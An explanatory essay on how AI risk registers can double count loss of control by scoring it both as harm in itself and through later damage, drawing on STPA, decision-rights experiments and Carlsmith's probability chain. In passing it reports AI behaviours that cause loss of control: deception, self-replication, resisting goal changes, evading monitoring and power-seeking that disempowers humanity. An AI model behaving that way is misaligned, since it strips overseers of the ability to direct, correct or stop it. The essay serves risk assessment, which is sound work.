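# Double counting when AI severity scales score loss of control both as a harm in itself and by its consequences

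## Loss of control, severity scores and the risk register

Organisations that build or use AI systems rank their risks partly by how bad each one would be. One of those risks is loss of control, a state in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or stop an AI system. Assessors may score it as severe because they consider it bad in itself, even if no damage follows, or because it makes later damage more likely. Some accept both reasons and enter a score for each. Double counting happens when the two scores measure the same harm, which then raises the total twice.

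Double counting matters because severity scores influence decisions. An inflated score can divert money and staff from risks that deserve them more, or stop a deployment that a sound score would have allowed. But an assessor who removes an apparent duplicate may instead remove a separate harm and leave the total too low. Few authors have written about this problem for AI. Decision analysis and safety engineering have dealt with similar problems for much longer, and most of the useful methods come from those fields.

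### What the register records

A risk register is a table that lists an organisation's risks, one to a row. It usually names a person responsible for each risk and the measures already in place. Organisations rank the risks by two other columns, likelihood and severity. Likelihood is the chance that the event happens within a stated period, often a year. Severity is how bad the event would be if it happened, and a severity scale is the rule for rating it. Some scales use words or numbers from 1 to 5, and others use amounts of money.

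Severity measures how bad an event would be if it happened, and likelihood is recorded separately. A warehouse fire that would cost $5 million has a severity of $5 million however likely it is. Many registers multiply severity by likelihood, so a 2% yearly chance of that fire comes to $100,000 a year. If someone counts the burnt stock twice and enters a severity of $8 million, the product rises to $160,000 and the fire ranks above risks that are actually worse.

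The entries allowed in the severity column depend on how risk is defined. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two definitions. ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, including good effects. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for writing safety standards, defines it as the probability and severity of harm to people. Ziosi and colleagues prefer the second for advanced AI because it concentrates on protecting human life. If keeping control is one of an organisation's objectives, losing it already counts as an effect under ISO 31000. Under Guide 51, an assessor must show either that losing control is itself harmful to people or that it leads to a later harm.

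Organisations should decide whether their severity scale counts loss of control as a harm in itself before an assessor fills in the loss-of-control row of the risk register. In the sequence that Ziosi and colleagues describe, organisations set the criteria for judging how significant a risk is at the planning stage, and estimate likelihood and consequences two stages later, during risk analysis.

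The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also uses probability and severity. It gives developers a way to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models, a group the Commission describes as small. Providers that sign it commit to estimating the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk they identify. The Code accepts several formats: a one-word grade such as "moderate" or "critical", a matrix that pairs "unlikely" with "high" impact, or a percentage range set against a range of damage in euros. The damage from an outage has a fairly obvious figure in euros, but there is no such figure for a week in which nobody could stop a model and nothing broke.

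### Two definitions

The Code's definition of loss of control is broad. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes it in full. The definition covers the risks that arise when people lose "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. It also lists possible origins, among them deception, self-replication and resistance to having goals changed. It sets no minimum duration or level of harm, so an hour without a working off switch could qualify.

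The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, defines loss of control much more narrowly. In its scenarios, one or more systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". It discusses only particularly severe cases in which an AI system actively undermines human control. It leaves out passive cases, in which people hand over so many decisions that they gradually lose control.

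*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) falls between the two. It requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control", and it includes passive scenarios as well as active ones. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled usage, and adopts the Safety Report's wording because it narrows the subject to catastrophic and existential risk, which suits a plan for emergencies.

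The narrow definition causes a problem for severity scoring because it counts an event as loss of control only if regaining control would be costly or impossible. An assessor who gives the row a high score because recovery would be expensive, and then lists the cost of recovery among the consequences, counts that cost twice. The broad definition avoids this problem because it describes only what people can no longer do and leaves the costs to other entries. It also fits a company's register better, because many failures of a company's own systems would end with the company back in control.

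Gruetzemacher notes that even loss of control in the narrow sense, where control can never return, will not always lead to extinction or catastrophe. Such scenarios would vary in severity, although most would probably leave people with a worse future than they could have had. So loss of control does not by itself determine how much damage follows, whether it lasts nine days or is permanent.

Neither definition specifies much about what control is. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) finds that existing work often leaves the term undefined, along with "what exactly is lost". This gap affects the severity column most, because nobody can score a loss without knowing what was lost. An assessor who has only a vague sense of it may score something more concrete instead, usually some later damage. The paper also argues that people can lose control without an AI system gaining it, since disruption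 alone can be enough, so a system can belong in the register without taking over anything.

### Loss or hazard

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method of hazard analysis that treats accidents as failures of control, gives safety engineers terms for separating what they ultimately want to prevent from the conditions that bring it about. The analyst makes this distinction in the first step, which includes listing the outcomes to prevent. The analyst then models who controls what and through which feedback, looks for control actions that would be unsafe in some context, and asks how those actions could come about.

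The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a loss as something that involves a thing of value to stakeholders and that they find unacceptable, such as death, property damage, pollution or lost reputation. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under a particular set of worst-case conditions in the surroundings. At a nuclear power plant, for example, the release of radioactive material is the hazard and the deaths are the loss. Whether the release leads to deaths depends on the wind and on how near the city is. The handbook lists hazards separately from losses mainly because engineers can do something about the release but cannot control the wind. A hazard need not end in a loss, since a chemical plant may leak while the weather carries the poison away from everyone.

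Loss of control can fit the definition of a hazard or of a loss. It looks like a hazard because it is a system state that people want to prevent and that leads to damage if conditions are bad enough. It can also fit the definition of a loss because, in the handbook's method, analysts ask stakeholders what they value and translate each value into a loss, with no restriction on what the value may be. If people value being in charge of their systems, then losing that position counts as a loss.

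The handbook's own examples show that losses and hazards can overlap. The handbook lists "loss of mission", which includes surveillance missions, as a loss, and "UAV does not complete surveillance mission" as a hazard linked to that loss. A drone's failure to finish its surveillance mission fits both lists. The words "loss" and "hazard" therefore describe an event's role in an analysis, and one event can have both roles.

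Barrett and colleagues find the same split in the literature on AI. One view, which they attribute to the researcher Francesca Gomez, is that loss of control is a harm in its own right, alongside financial loss or loss of life. The other, which they call the more commonly cited, is that loss of control leads to a hazardous state that may in turn lead to harm, and only the consequences are harmful. They do not argue for one view over the other, though their worked example follows the second. In the example, an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to monitor chats for bomb threats. The hazard is a threat that nobody has identified. The only loss they list is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, so the agency's loss of control over its agent does not count as a loss.

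*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to a generic AI company that uses coding agents internally. It defines loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes an AI system makes in time to prevent serious harm. That definition reads like a description of a hazard, but the paper also lists "loss of human agency or control" over the company's infrastructure or code as one of six losses, alongside lost revenue and damaged reputation. It links one of its hazards, a deployment whose dependencies prevent a safe rollback or shutdown, to the losses of reputation, revenue and control.

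This causes no problem within STPA, because analysts use the links to trace each hazard to the outcomes it threatens. They may rank the losses, but the method does not require them to add the losses up. A register with numerical severities does require a sum, so if the figure for lost control already includes some of the lost revenue, adding the three linked losses counts that revenue twice.

A company's risk register also has to specify whose losses it counts, because customers or the public may value control differently than the company's managers do. Carlucci and colleagues restrict their list to outcomes that the developer's own stakeholders would find unacceptable. They treat society as a separate, higher-level stakeholder and warn against conflating the two.

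### A running example

A small example with invented numbers makes the problem easier to handle. Real estimates would be hard to get because, as Carlucci and colleagues point out, catastrophic loss of control has no historical precedent from which to estimate a rate, and tests of how inclined AI systems are to cause it are still immature.

A company lets an AI agent manage its cloud services. Its risk register lists an event in which nobody can stop or redirect the agent for nine days. The company measures severity in units of $1 million.

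| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Yearly chance of losing control for nine days | 2% |
| What people would give up to avoid the loss of control, even if nothing else followed | 4 units |
| Cost of a major outage | 100 units |
| Yearly chance of a major outage with control intact | 1% |
| Yearly chance of a major outage after control is lost | 11% |

The 2% belongs in the likelihood column, and the other figures all bear on severity. The 4 units are what it would be worth to the people concerned to avoid those nine days if they knew that no outage or other damage would follow. The 100 units are the harm from an outage, whatever its cause. The last two figures connect the outage to the loss of control. Any calculation of the added damage has to start from the difference between them, since some outages would have happened anyway.

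Under the Code's definition, the nine days are loss of control. The company does regain control, so the nine days probably don't meet the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* unless regaining it proves extremely costly. In STPA's terms, the outage is a loss. The nine days are both a hazard, because they would lead to an outage under bad enough conditions, and a loss, because people would pay to avoid them even if no outage followed.

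The two kinds of figure also depend on different things. The Safety Report lists three features of a deployment that affect how severe a loss of control could be: how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources the AI system can access, and what it has permission to do. An agent that runs cloud services rates high on all three. If the company moved the same agent to answering customers' questions, with no access to the servers, nine days without control would hardly affect the chance of an outage. People might still dislike being unable to stop it and be willing to give up something to avoid that.

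Suppose the company's register scores the loss of control itself and adds a second score for the raised risk of an outage. Both scores may be warranted, since people may mind the nine days for their own sake as well as the outage, and leaving out either would understate the severity. But the assessor may have scored loss of control as severe because an agent that nobody can stop might bring the services down. The second score would then count the same concern twice. The register's entries could be identical in both cases, so the company can't tell from the scores alone whether it has double counted.

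## Loss of control as a harm in itself

Whether the register in the example double counts depends on what its 4 units measure. The company intends them to measure the intrinsic component of severity, which would remain even if no further damage followed the loss of control. If the company has no reason to think this harm exists, it should enter zero, because all of the severity then lies in damage that may come later.

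### Distress

In an October 2025 post, "We need a harm severity impact scale for loss of control", Francesca Gomez argued for scoring loss of control as a harm in its own right. In Barrett and colleagues' summary of her argument, the harm is psychological, and people need to prevent it regardless of other consequences.

Safety engineers have traditionally worked to reduce physical harm to people, property and the environment. In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns, Stoneham and colleagues (2025) argue for adding psychological harm where AI is concerned, partly because debates over social media revealed psychological risks to users. They advise against adding systemic harms, because current safety methods could not handle them. Their approach would count an engineer's distress at being unable to stop an agent, but probably not a society's gradual loss of say over its institutions.

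But distress is a consequence of losing control, just as an outage might be. If a company's engineers sleep badly for nine nights because they know that nobody can stop the agent, their distress comes from their belief that control has been lost. They would not be distressed if nobody noticed the loss, and they would lose just as much sleep if a faulty dashboard reported that the off switch had failed when it still worked.

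If the harm is distress, the company should list it with the other consequences. The distress may well be serious, and the company could estimate it from sick leave or staff surveys. But scoring loss of control apart from its effects would need an argument that also applies to people who feel no distress.

### The argument from self-direction

A stronger argument leaves feelings out:

1. Directing one's own affairs has value apart from the results.
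2. People who lose control of an AI system direct less of their own affairs.
3. So losing control of an AI system is a harm apart from its results.

The conclusion also assumes that people are worse off when they lose something valuable in itself, which few would dispute. The argument applies even when nobody notices the loss, since people can have less control over their affairs without knowing it.

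The claim about the value of self-direction has a long history in philosophy, and Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, collects several versions. Kant counted self-control as part of a person's inner worth, but only when joined with a good will. Jeremy Waldron treats it as an aspect of human dignity. Martha Nussbaum lists ten capabilities that make up a good and dignified life, including control over one's environment, meaning political participation and the right to work and hold property. She holds that these capabilities are good as ends as well as means.

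All of these are about people governing themselves or sharing in the government of their society, rather than about being able to switch off software. The argument therefore depends on the claim that someone who loses control of an AI system also loses some control over their own affairs.

### Controlling a system and controlling one's affairs

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* separates control of an AI system from control of what people ultimately care about, such as a reliable supply of food. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that would not come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably. In its example, a farmer brings in a great harvest but stays hungry because they cannot cook.

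People can lose either kind of control while keeping the other. Suppose the company's agent only answers customers' questions, and nobody can stop it for nine days. The company can take down the chat page and put staff on the phones. It has lost control of the agent but still controls its customer service. The reverse also happens. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* mentions courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence. The judges lose some control over their proceedings, even though each AI system may be doing exactly what its user asked.

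So losing control of an AI system reduces people's control of their affairs only to the extent that their goals depend on the system and they have no other way of reaching them. Even then, they may lose control at one level and keep it at another. The company might be unable to choose which server handles a job but still decide which services it sells.

The definition can mislead an assessor, because half of it concerns achieving goals. An assessor who calls the nine days bad "because we couldn't meet our goals" has described later damage, such as an outage when the company fails to keep its services running. The intrinsic component has to rest on the company's inability to decide what its own systems did, even if they happened to do what it would have chosen.

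*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) is more precise about what people might lose. It distinguishes three forms of disempowerment, which differ in how closely they are tied to results.

Incapacitation means that people lose the capacity to build a good life: to get food and shelter, form friendships and do things they find meaningful. Much of the harm lies in what people then go without, so most of it belongs with the later damage. Disenfranchisement means that humans lose influence over the direction of civilisation. Someone could object to that even if civilisation went well, much as citizens might object to losing the vote under a competent ruler.

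Domination is illegitimate power over people, where power is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not. A coach who sets a team's training with the players' consent and for their good has power over them but does not dominate them. Bales follows the philosopher Philip Pettit in allowing that domination can exist even if nobody uses the power. Domination is the best candidate for a harm in itself because it can be complete before any damage occurs. Bales acknowledges that some will deny that unused power disempowers anyone.

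The nine days in the example involve little of any of these. The agent cannot make the staff do much, and nobody's life gets worse unless the services fail. By contrast, if officials can no longer correct a system that decides who receives welfare benefits, claimants are subject to a power that nobody can hold accountable, even in a month when every decision is right. The argument from self-direction therefore supports at most a small intrinsic component for the cloud agent, but a larger one for systems with power over people.

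Bales mostly leaves open whether disempowerment is bad, and notes that a cruel dictator losing control over a society is different from a loss of democratic control. An assessor scoring loss of control in a register therefore also has to ask whose control was lost and whether they had any claim to it.

### Two objections

Nyholm gives a reason to doubt that control of an AI system has value in itself. People value self-control for its own sake, and many admire a violinist's control of the instrument in the same way. Control over another person is usually bad in itself. Where an AI system is simply a tool, Nyholm thinks control over it is typically good as a means, and losing it is typically bad because of the risk. On that view, the intrinsic component for the cloud agent is zero. Nyholm adds that wanting complete control over a robot that looks and behaves like a human being may symbolise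 a wish to control people. That would be a reason to have less control over the robot, although having less might also be unsafe.

Nyholm also offers a way to answer the objection for some systems. When people use an AI system to pursue their own goals, they can be said to act through it, so controlling the system is a form of self-control. Nyholm compares someone who loses control of an AI system with someone who drives drunk and loses control of the car. The idea can also apply to organisations, so a hospital that fails to control its AI systems lacks self-control as a group.

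The comparison fits the cloud agent fairly well, since the agent is supposed to do the company's own work. But it mainly shows that the company deserves criticism. A drunk driver who reaches home safely has behaved badly without necessarily harming anyone, and a severity scale measures harm. To justify a score on this basis, the company would have to hold that losing part of its own agency makes it, or the people in it, worse off.

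Another reply, which does not rely on the idea of acting through a machine, is that people can mind being subject to something without valuing control over it. A homeowner whose lodger refuses to leave wants the house back and has no wish to run the lodger's life. Likewise, engineers might object to an agent they cannot remove from their servers even if they see nothing good in controlling agents as such. On this view, the harm depends on how far the agent intrudes on what people are entitled to decide, so it is again larger for some systems than for others.

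The other objection is that people think loss of control is bad in itself only because they fear what will follow. Most of the examples they know, from runaway cars to runaway software, are bad because something gets damaged. People asked to imagine nine days without control and without damage may accept that condition and still picture an outage. The 4 units would then be a score for possible damage, which the outage score already covers.

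To settle this, an investigator has to know what each person expects to gain or lose by keeping control, and see whether they pay more than that to keep it. Asking people to imagine harder can't show this, but economists have built laboratory settings that can.

### Measuring the price of control

*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) reports a two-part experiment with pairs of participants. In each pair, one participant, the principal, could keep the right to make a decision or hand it to the other, the agent.

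The first part found the point at which the principal was indifferent between keeping the decision and delegating it. Someone who cares only about results is indifferent when the two options offer equally good prospects, but someone who values the right to decide is indifferent only when the prospects from delegating are better by enough to make up for losing that right.

In the second part, the experimenters removed the decision right. They turned the two options into a pair of lotteries, based on the principal's earlier choices, and measured how much money each lottery was worth to that person. A principal who cared only about results should have valued the two lotteries equally. Suppose, using invented figures, that someone values the lottery that matches keeping control at $10 and the one that matches delegation at $11.50. That person was indifferent between the options when keeping control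 included the right to decide, so the right must have been worth $1.50. Most participants put a positive value on the right to decide.

This method addresses the objection about feared damage. If the delegation lottery captures what a principal expected to go wrong after delegating, those expectations should lower the lottery's value too. Only the part of the preference unrelated to payments then remains.

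Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, asked participants to bet either on themselves or on a partner answering a quiz question correctly. Participants saw each question for 15 seconds and stated the chance that they, or their partner, would get it right. The experimenters paid them in a way that rewarded honest estimates. Participants learned only afterwards that they would be choosing between bets. Each bet paid $20 if one named person answered one question correctly and nothing otherwise. An earlier working paper, also titled *The Control Premium* (2012), describes the procedure at length.

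Because both bets had the same two possible payments, a participant's attitude to risk made no difference. Someone who cared only about money would pick the bet they had rated more likely to win. If a participant rated their own chance at 50% and the partner's at 55%, betting on themselves lowered their expected payment by $1.

If participants had wanted only to make the most money, they would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of the decisions, given their own stated beliefs. They did so in 64.9%, about one extra decision in twelve. The average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings from the bets to keep control. Overconfidence cannot explain the gap, because the 56.4% is based on the chances of success that participants stated, which would already reflect any overconfidence.

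People also know more about their own abilities than about a stranger's, and may avoid the bet they know less about. Owens and colleagues tested this by showing one group of participants how confident the partner was about the question. Another group also saw the partner's score on a preliminary quiz and the share of earlier participants who had answered the question correctly. The extra information hardly reduced the premium.

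The method may have understated the premium. Participants saw their own estimates on the screen when they chose a bet, so anyone who chose the less likely bet was openly giving up money. In a separate version without stated estimates, participants bet on themselves significantly more often.

Participants varied widely around the average. In the working paper, the most common premium was zero, more than a quarter of participants had a positive premium, and some preferred not to have control. These results show that some people, though not necessarily everyone, will pay for control itself when they have little else at stake. A company that took 4 units from a survey of its staff would therefore need to know whether the concern was widely shared or a few people's strong feelings had raised the figure.

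### From the laboratory to AI systems

The register contains nothing suitable for an assessor to apply the 8% to 15% to. In the experiment, that range was a share of what someone expected to earn from a bet, whereas the $100 million outage is a possible loss. Applying the range to the outage would give an intrinsic component of 8 to 15 units, but nothing in the experiment suggests that the value of control rises in proportion to the damage that could follow.

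The participants' situation also differed from loss of control over an AI system. They were choosing whether to rely on someone else, whereas a company that loses control of an AI agent has already made that choice and can no longer reverse it. The experiments measured how much people value keeping a task or decision rather than handing it over. People may value the ability to take it back more or less than that.

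How much this matters depends on why people value control, and researchers disagree about why. Ferreira and colleagues (2020), in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, ran experiments in France and Japan to test whether people value control because they want power, independence from others or self-reliance. Participants in both countries valued control for itself, and self-reliance was the only significant motive. Neri and Rommeswinkel, in *Freedom, Power and Interference*, found that dislike of interference by others explained more of the value people place on control than a preference for freedom or power did.

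If people mainly value self-reliance, the company gave up most of it when it put the agent in charge of its cloud services. It has little left to lose when the off switch fails months later, so the laboratory results give hardly any support to the 4 units. If people mainly dislike interference, losing the off switch could matter a great deal, because the company can no longer end the interference when it wants to. But that assumes people react to an AI agent as they do to another person. Experimenters can check this by repeating the Bartling design with a bot as the agent. If the premium disappears, that would show it depended on the agent being a person.

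Neither explanation gives much support to a manager who scores the row highly because they want to be in charge. The desire for power was not a significant motive in the French and Japanese experiments, and in the other experiment it mattered less than dislike of interference.

Generalising from individuals to a society is harder still. A participant who bets on their own answer fully controls whether they try, whereas a citizen has only a tiny share of control over a national welfare system. It is unclear whether the values citizens place on their shares add up to the value of self-government. Groups may not even behave like the individuals in them. When experimenters made teams the decision-makers, teams that agreed easily placed little or no value on the right to decide, while teams that quarrelled valued it very highly.

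So the experiments weaken the claim that people care about control only because they fear damage, but they can't be used to set a number in the register. To get its 4 units, the company would have to ask the people involved about the nine days themselves.

### Three hard cases

Suppose that the agent runs the cloud services better than any engineer could, that nobody can stop it, and that everyone is certain it will go on running them well. This case separates the fear of damage from other objections to losing control. If an assessor's score for loss of control falls to zero here, it measured only possible damage. If the score stays above zero, the assessor also objects to depending on a power that nobody can check.

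Whether that objection is reasonable depends partly on what counts as domination. Bales discusses a strict view, on which power over people is acceptable only if its holder uses it for their benefit, and a looser view, on which it is enough that they benefit. An agent that keeps the services running because its training rewarded uptime meets only the looser standard. Bales favours the strict view, and adds that the harm of domination has to be weighed against the benefits.

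*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a response to a paper about humans slowly losing influence, puts much more weight than that paper on the benefits of handing decisions to AI. It argues that this could be a very good outcome if the AI is aligned, meaning roughly that it shares people's aims. It describes humans as selfish and often incompetent, and argues that refusing to hand over decisions could be a grave mistake. It adds that an aligned system might even increase people's effective control of their situation. Keeping control can also be dangerous in itself. Nyholm repeats an example from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in which a self-driving car obeys a passenger's order to stop in the middle of a motorway and causes a crash.

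These are good reasons to think that the benevolent agent leaves people better off overall. They do not show that the intrinsic component is zero, because something can be a real loss and still be worth accepting. Deciding to hand over control also differs from finding that it has gone, because the decision is itself an exercise of self-direction. The company should record the loss and the benefit as separate entries. A register that follows ISO 31000 can include both, because the standard counts good effects too.

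In the next case, the off switch fails for three seconds one night and then works again. Nobody tries to use it or ever finds out, and the failure causes no distress or damage. People did lack the ability to turn the system off for those three seconds, much as someone asleep in a locked bedroom lacks the ability to leave.

In the example, nine days (777,600 seconds) are worth $4 million. If the intrinsic component grows in proportion to time, three seconds are worth about $15, which no severity scale needs to record. A three-second failure may not even count as a loss of control, because the European Commission's definition and the one in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* both concern reliable control. Engineers usually judge reliability over a long period, for example by requiring equipment to work 95% of the time, and a switch that fails for three seconds a year easily meets that standard.

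The short duration and the lack of notice are separate issues, though. Suppose the switch fails for the full nine days and still nobody notices. If the harm is distress, the score is still zero. If the harm is that people could not direct their own systems, the score should be about the same as for nine days that everybody knew about, less whatever the staff would have paid to avoid the worry. An assessor who finds a high score for nine unnoticed days absurd probably had distress in mind, and should record the figure under consequences instead.

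The last case concerns people who never controlled the system. The company's customers had no off switch before the nine days and have none afterwards. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites critics who make the same point about AI in general, arguing that humans never had control and so cannot lose it.

This goes too far as a general claim, because control always belongs to someone. The company's engineers could stop the agent in May but not in June, so they lost something whether or not the customers did. Customers may also have had indirect control. Nyholm notes that a passenger controls a car by instructing the driver. Similarly, a customer with a contract and a phone number may be able to get the company to change what its agent does. When the engineers lose control, customers also lose any indirect control they had through the company.

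Customers who had no such influence have lost no control. They may still object, for instance, that a system with power over them was never accountable to them. But that was already true before the nine days, so it does not belong in a row for an event with a 2% chance of happening each year. It would be a mistake to multiply what one engineer would pay to avoid the nine days by the number of customers. The customers could still suffer most of the damage if the services went down.

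## Loss of control as a raised chance of later damage

The consequence component is the later damage that people should expect because control was lost, beyond what they would have expected anyway. It includes an outage that hits the company's customers. *What it means for an event to harm* gives the similar example of smoking, which is harmful because of its effects, such as lung cancer.

### Added probability times size

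For each kind of damage, an assessor needs its chance after loss of control, its chance over the same period with control intact, and its size. The added probability is the chance after loss of control minus the chance with control intact. The assessor multiplies it by the size of the damage and adds up the results:

consequence component = Σ (pᵢ − bᵢ) × sᵢ

Here pᵢ is the chance of damage i after loss of control, bᵢ is its chance with control intact, and sᵢ is its size. In the running example, the only damage is a major outage, so the component is (0.11 − 0.01) × 100 = 10 units.

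Using the full 11% would give 11 units. The extra unit is damage the company already expected in a normal year, which it probably counts in a row for ordinary outages. The mistake is small here because outages are rare when control is intact. If the normal chance of an outage were 9%, the right answer would be 2 units, and 11 would be more than five times too high.

Srivastava (2026) makes the same subtraction in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy AI systems. He or she defines incremental loss as the loss with the AI system minus the loss under a stated baseline, and notes that it can be negative. If the company's engineers caused more outages by interfering than the agent did when left alone, losing control of the agent would reduce the expected damage, and the component would be negative.

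The chance of damage with control and the chance without it must be estimated under otherwise identical circumstances. Suppose an intruder disables the off switch and also sabotages the servers. Outages will often follow, but many of them would have happened even with a working switch. The assessor should therefore compare this case with a year in which the intruder sabotaged the servers but the switch still worked. Comparing it with an ordinary year would attribute outages caused by the sabotage to the loss of control.

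Expected damages can be added even when the damages tend to occur together, as long as none is counted twice. Lost sales are counted twice if they have their own entry and the figure for outages already includes them. When nobody knows how much the entries overlap, Srivastava puts the combined figure between the largest single entry and the sum of them all. With 10 units for outages and 6 for lost sales, it lies between 10 and 16.

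The 10 units are also an average. The company will lose either nothing or 100 units, and it might survive a loss of 10 but not one of 100. Srivastava therefore asks for a separate estimate of the loss in a severe but plausible scenario, which here would be at least 100.

### The time window

The 1% and the 11% both cover the year after control is lost, although the loss lasts nine days. A year makes sense because an agent can leave faults behind. Suppose that 6 of the 10 added percentage points come from outages during the nine days, and 4 from unreviewed changes that bring the services down months later. A nine-day window would then give 6 units and miss the rest.

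Both chances must cover the same time window. The normal chance of an outage in nine days is only about 0.025%. Subtracting that from the yearly chance of 11% gives almost 11 units, so nearly all of the error that the subtraction was meant to remove remains.

A longer window can also hide the harm of damage arriving early. If old equipment would have failed within three years anyway, a loss of control that makes it fail this year barely changes the three-year chance of an outage, but the company suffers the outage up to two years sooner. The company should choose the window before anyone estimates the chances, and record any harm from early damage separately.

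The start of the window is harder to determine. Carlucci and colleagues' definition counts an agent as already out of control if it can bring down the services in ten minutes and stopping it would take an hour, even if nobody has tried to stop it. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay named after a book by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, describes loss of control as a process of breaches and escalations more than a single moment. A register still needs a starting point, and a workable one is the earliest time when an attempt to stop the agent would have failed.

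The severity of a loss of control covers only the damage that comes after it. If the agent deleted $3 million worth of data on Monday and the engineers lost the ability to stop the agent on Tuesday, the deletion belongs in a separate row.

Losing control can also make an outage more damaging, because nobody can limit it. Suppose an outage causes 130 units of damage when the engineers cannot intervene and 100 when they can. The expected damage is then 0.11 × 130 = 14.3 units after loss of control and 0.01 × 100 = 1 unit with control intact. The component is the difference between these, which rises from 10 to 13.3 units entirely because the outage is larger. An assessor who has used the 130 figure should not add another entry for being unable to limit the damage.

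People may also cause damage while regaining control. In the emergencies that Gruetzemacher considers, they might have to shut down networks or power supplies, which could break supply chains and cut off life-support equipment. The cloud company might have to switch off a whole data centre on the ninth day. That shutdown counts as a consequence of losing control, because the company would not have needed it if the off switch had worked.

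### Chains of conditional probabilities

The 11% is a conditional probability, the chance of later damage given that control has been lost. Keeping it separate from the 2% chance of losing control lets an assessor change one figure without changing the other. A better off switch might lower the 2%, while a backup supplier might lower the 11%.

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is an influential early example of a longer chain. Carlsmith divided one route to disaster by 2070 into six steps and estimated the chance of each, given all the steps before it.

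| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| Building highly capable AI systems that plan and understand strategy becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that would | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
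| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilisation. The first five steps of Carlsmith's argument, which lead to human disempowerment, have a combined probability of about 5.4%. Including the sixth, from disempowerment to existential catastrophe, gives about 5.1%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. The figures are now mainly of historical interest, but the structure is still useful because it treats disempowerment and catastrophe as separate steps.

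A register that scores the disempowerment of humanity should not count the trillion dollars of damage toward the severity of disempowerment, because that damage has already happened by the time disempowerment is complete.

The last step is a judgment about whether disempowerment would amount to a catastrophe, not a prediction of a later event. That judgment depends partly on what AI systems would do with the future and partly on how bad it is for people to lose their say. Carlsmith leaves some room for a good outcome, for example if the systems had good aims. An assessor who puts the 95% into the consequence component and also scores disempowerment as bad in itself may therefore count part of the intrinsic harm twice. The 95% also doesn't measure how much loss of control raises the chance of catastrophe. To estimate that, the assessor would have to subtract the chance of an equally bad catastrophe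 with humans still in charge, such as a nuclear war, and Carlsmith's chain has no step for that.

More recently, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) applied similar chains to particular AI systems in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, borrowing a method from nuclear power and aerospace that traces the steps from a fault to an accident. In a simplified version, the assessor multiplies the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, and the chance that harm follows if they do. The assessor assigns a severity level to the final outcome and estimates the chance of reaching that level within a stated period.

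In such a chain, loss of control is a step on the way to harm and has no severity score of its own. This prevents double counting but leaves out any harm that loss of control does in itself. The method also estimates total risk, so a company that wanted to know how much risk the loss of control adds would have to do the assessment twice, once with control lost and once with it intact. Even then, the two results could be the same, because the method sorts likelihoods into wide bands. The top band runs from odds of 1:1 to 1:10. If losing control raised the chance of an outage that does 100 units of damage from 11% to 50%, expected damage would rise by 39 units but the band would not change.

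Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, separate out baseline risk by estimating the risk without AI and then how much AI adds to it, mainly for cyberattacks. They say this works differently for loss of control because there is no baseline. That is true if the baseline is a world without AI, which has no AI system to lose control of. A register needs a different baseline, the same agent with control intact, and for the cloud company this gives the 1%.

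Other researchers measure only how close a system is to loss of control. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, tested 13 models for misaligned motives, harmful capabilities and the ability to evade monitoring, and multiplied the three results to get one score. The score correlated at 0.84 with how often the models pursued harmful goals undetected in simulations, and at 0.57 for individual models in individual scenarios.

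This "loss-of-control score" belongs in the likelihood column, since it does not estimate what happens after control is lost. The capability tests, however, cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and these capabilities also affect how much damage a system could do. A company could reasonably use those results in both columns, because a more capable system may be more likely to escape control and more damaging once it has. But it should not put the combined score in the severity column.

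### Option value

Control is also useful because it lets people correct mistakes they discover later. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping such a choice open. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied it in decisions such as whether to permanently develop a natural area. They showed that if people may learn more later, a simple comparison of expected benefits overstates the value of an irreversible step.

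Suppose a dam is equally likely to turn out to be worth 10 units more than the untouched valley or 8 units less, and planners could learn which by waiting a year, with no loss from the delay. Building now is worth 1 unit on average. Waiting is worth 5, because the planners would build only after good news, and half of 10 is 5. Planners who forgot that they could act on the news would value waiting at only 1, since they would expect to build next year whatever they learned.

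Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the Concept of Option Value*, defined option value as the difference between the value of waiting with and without the use of later information. Here, the option value is 4. Planners who valued waiting at 5 and then added 4 for keeping their options open would count the option value twice, because the 5 already includes it.

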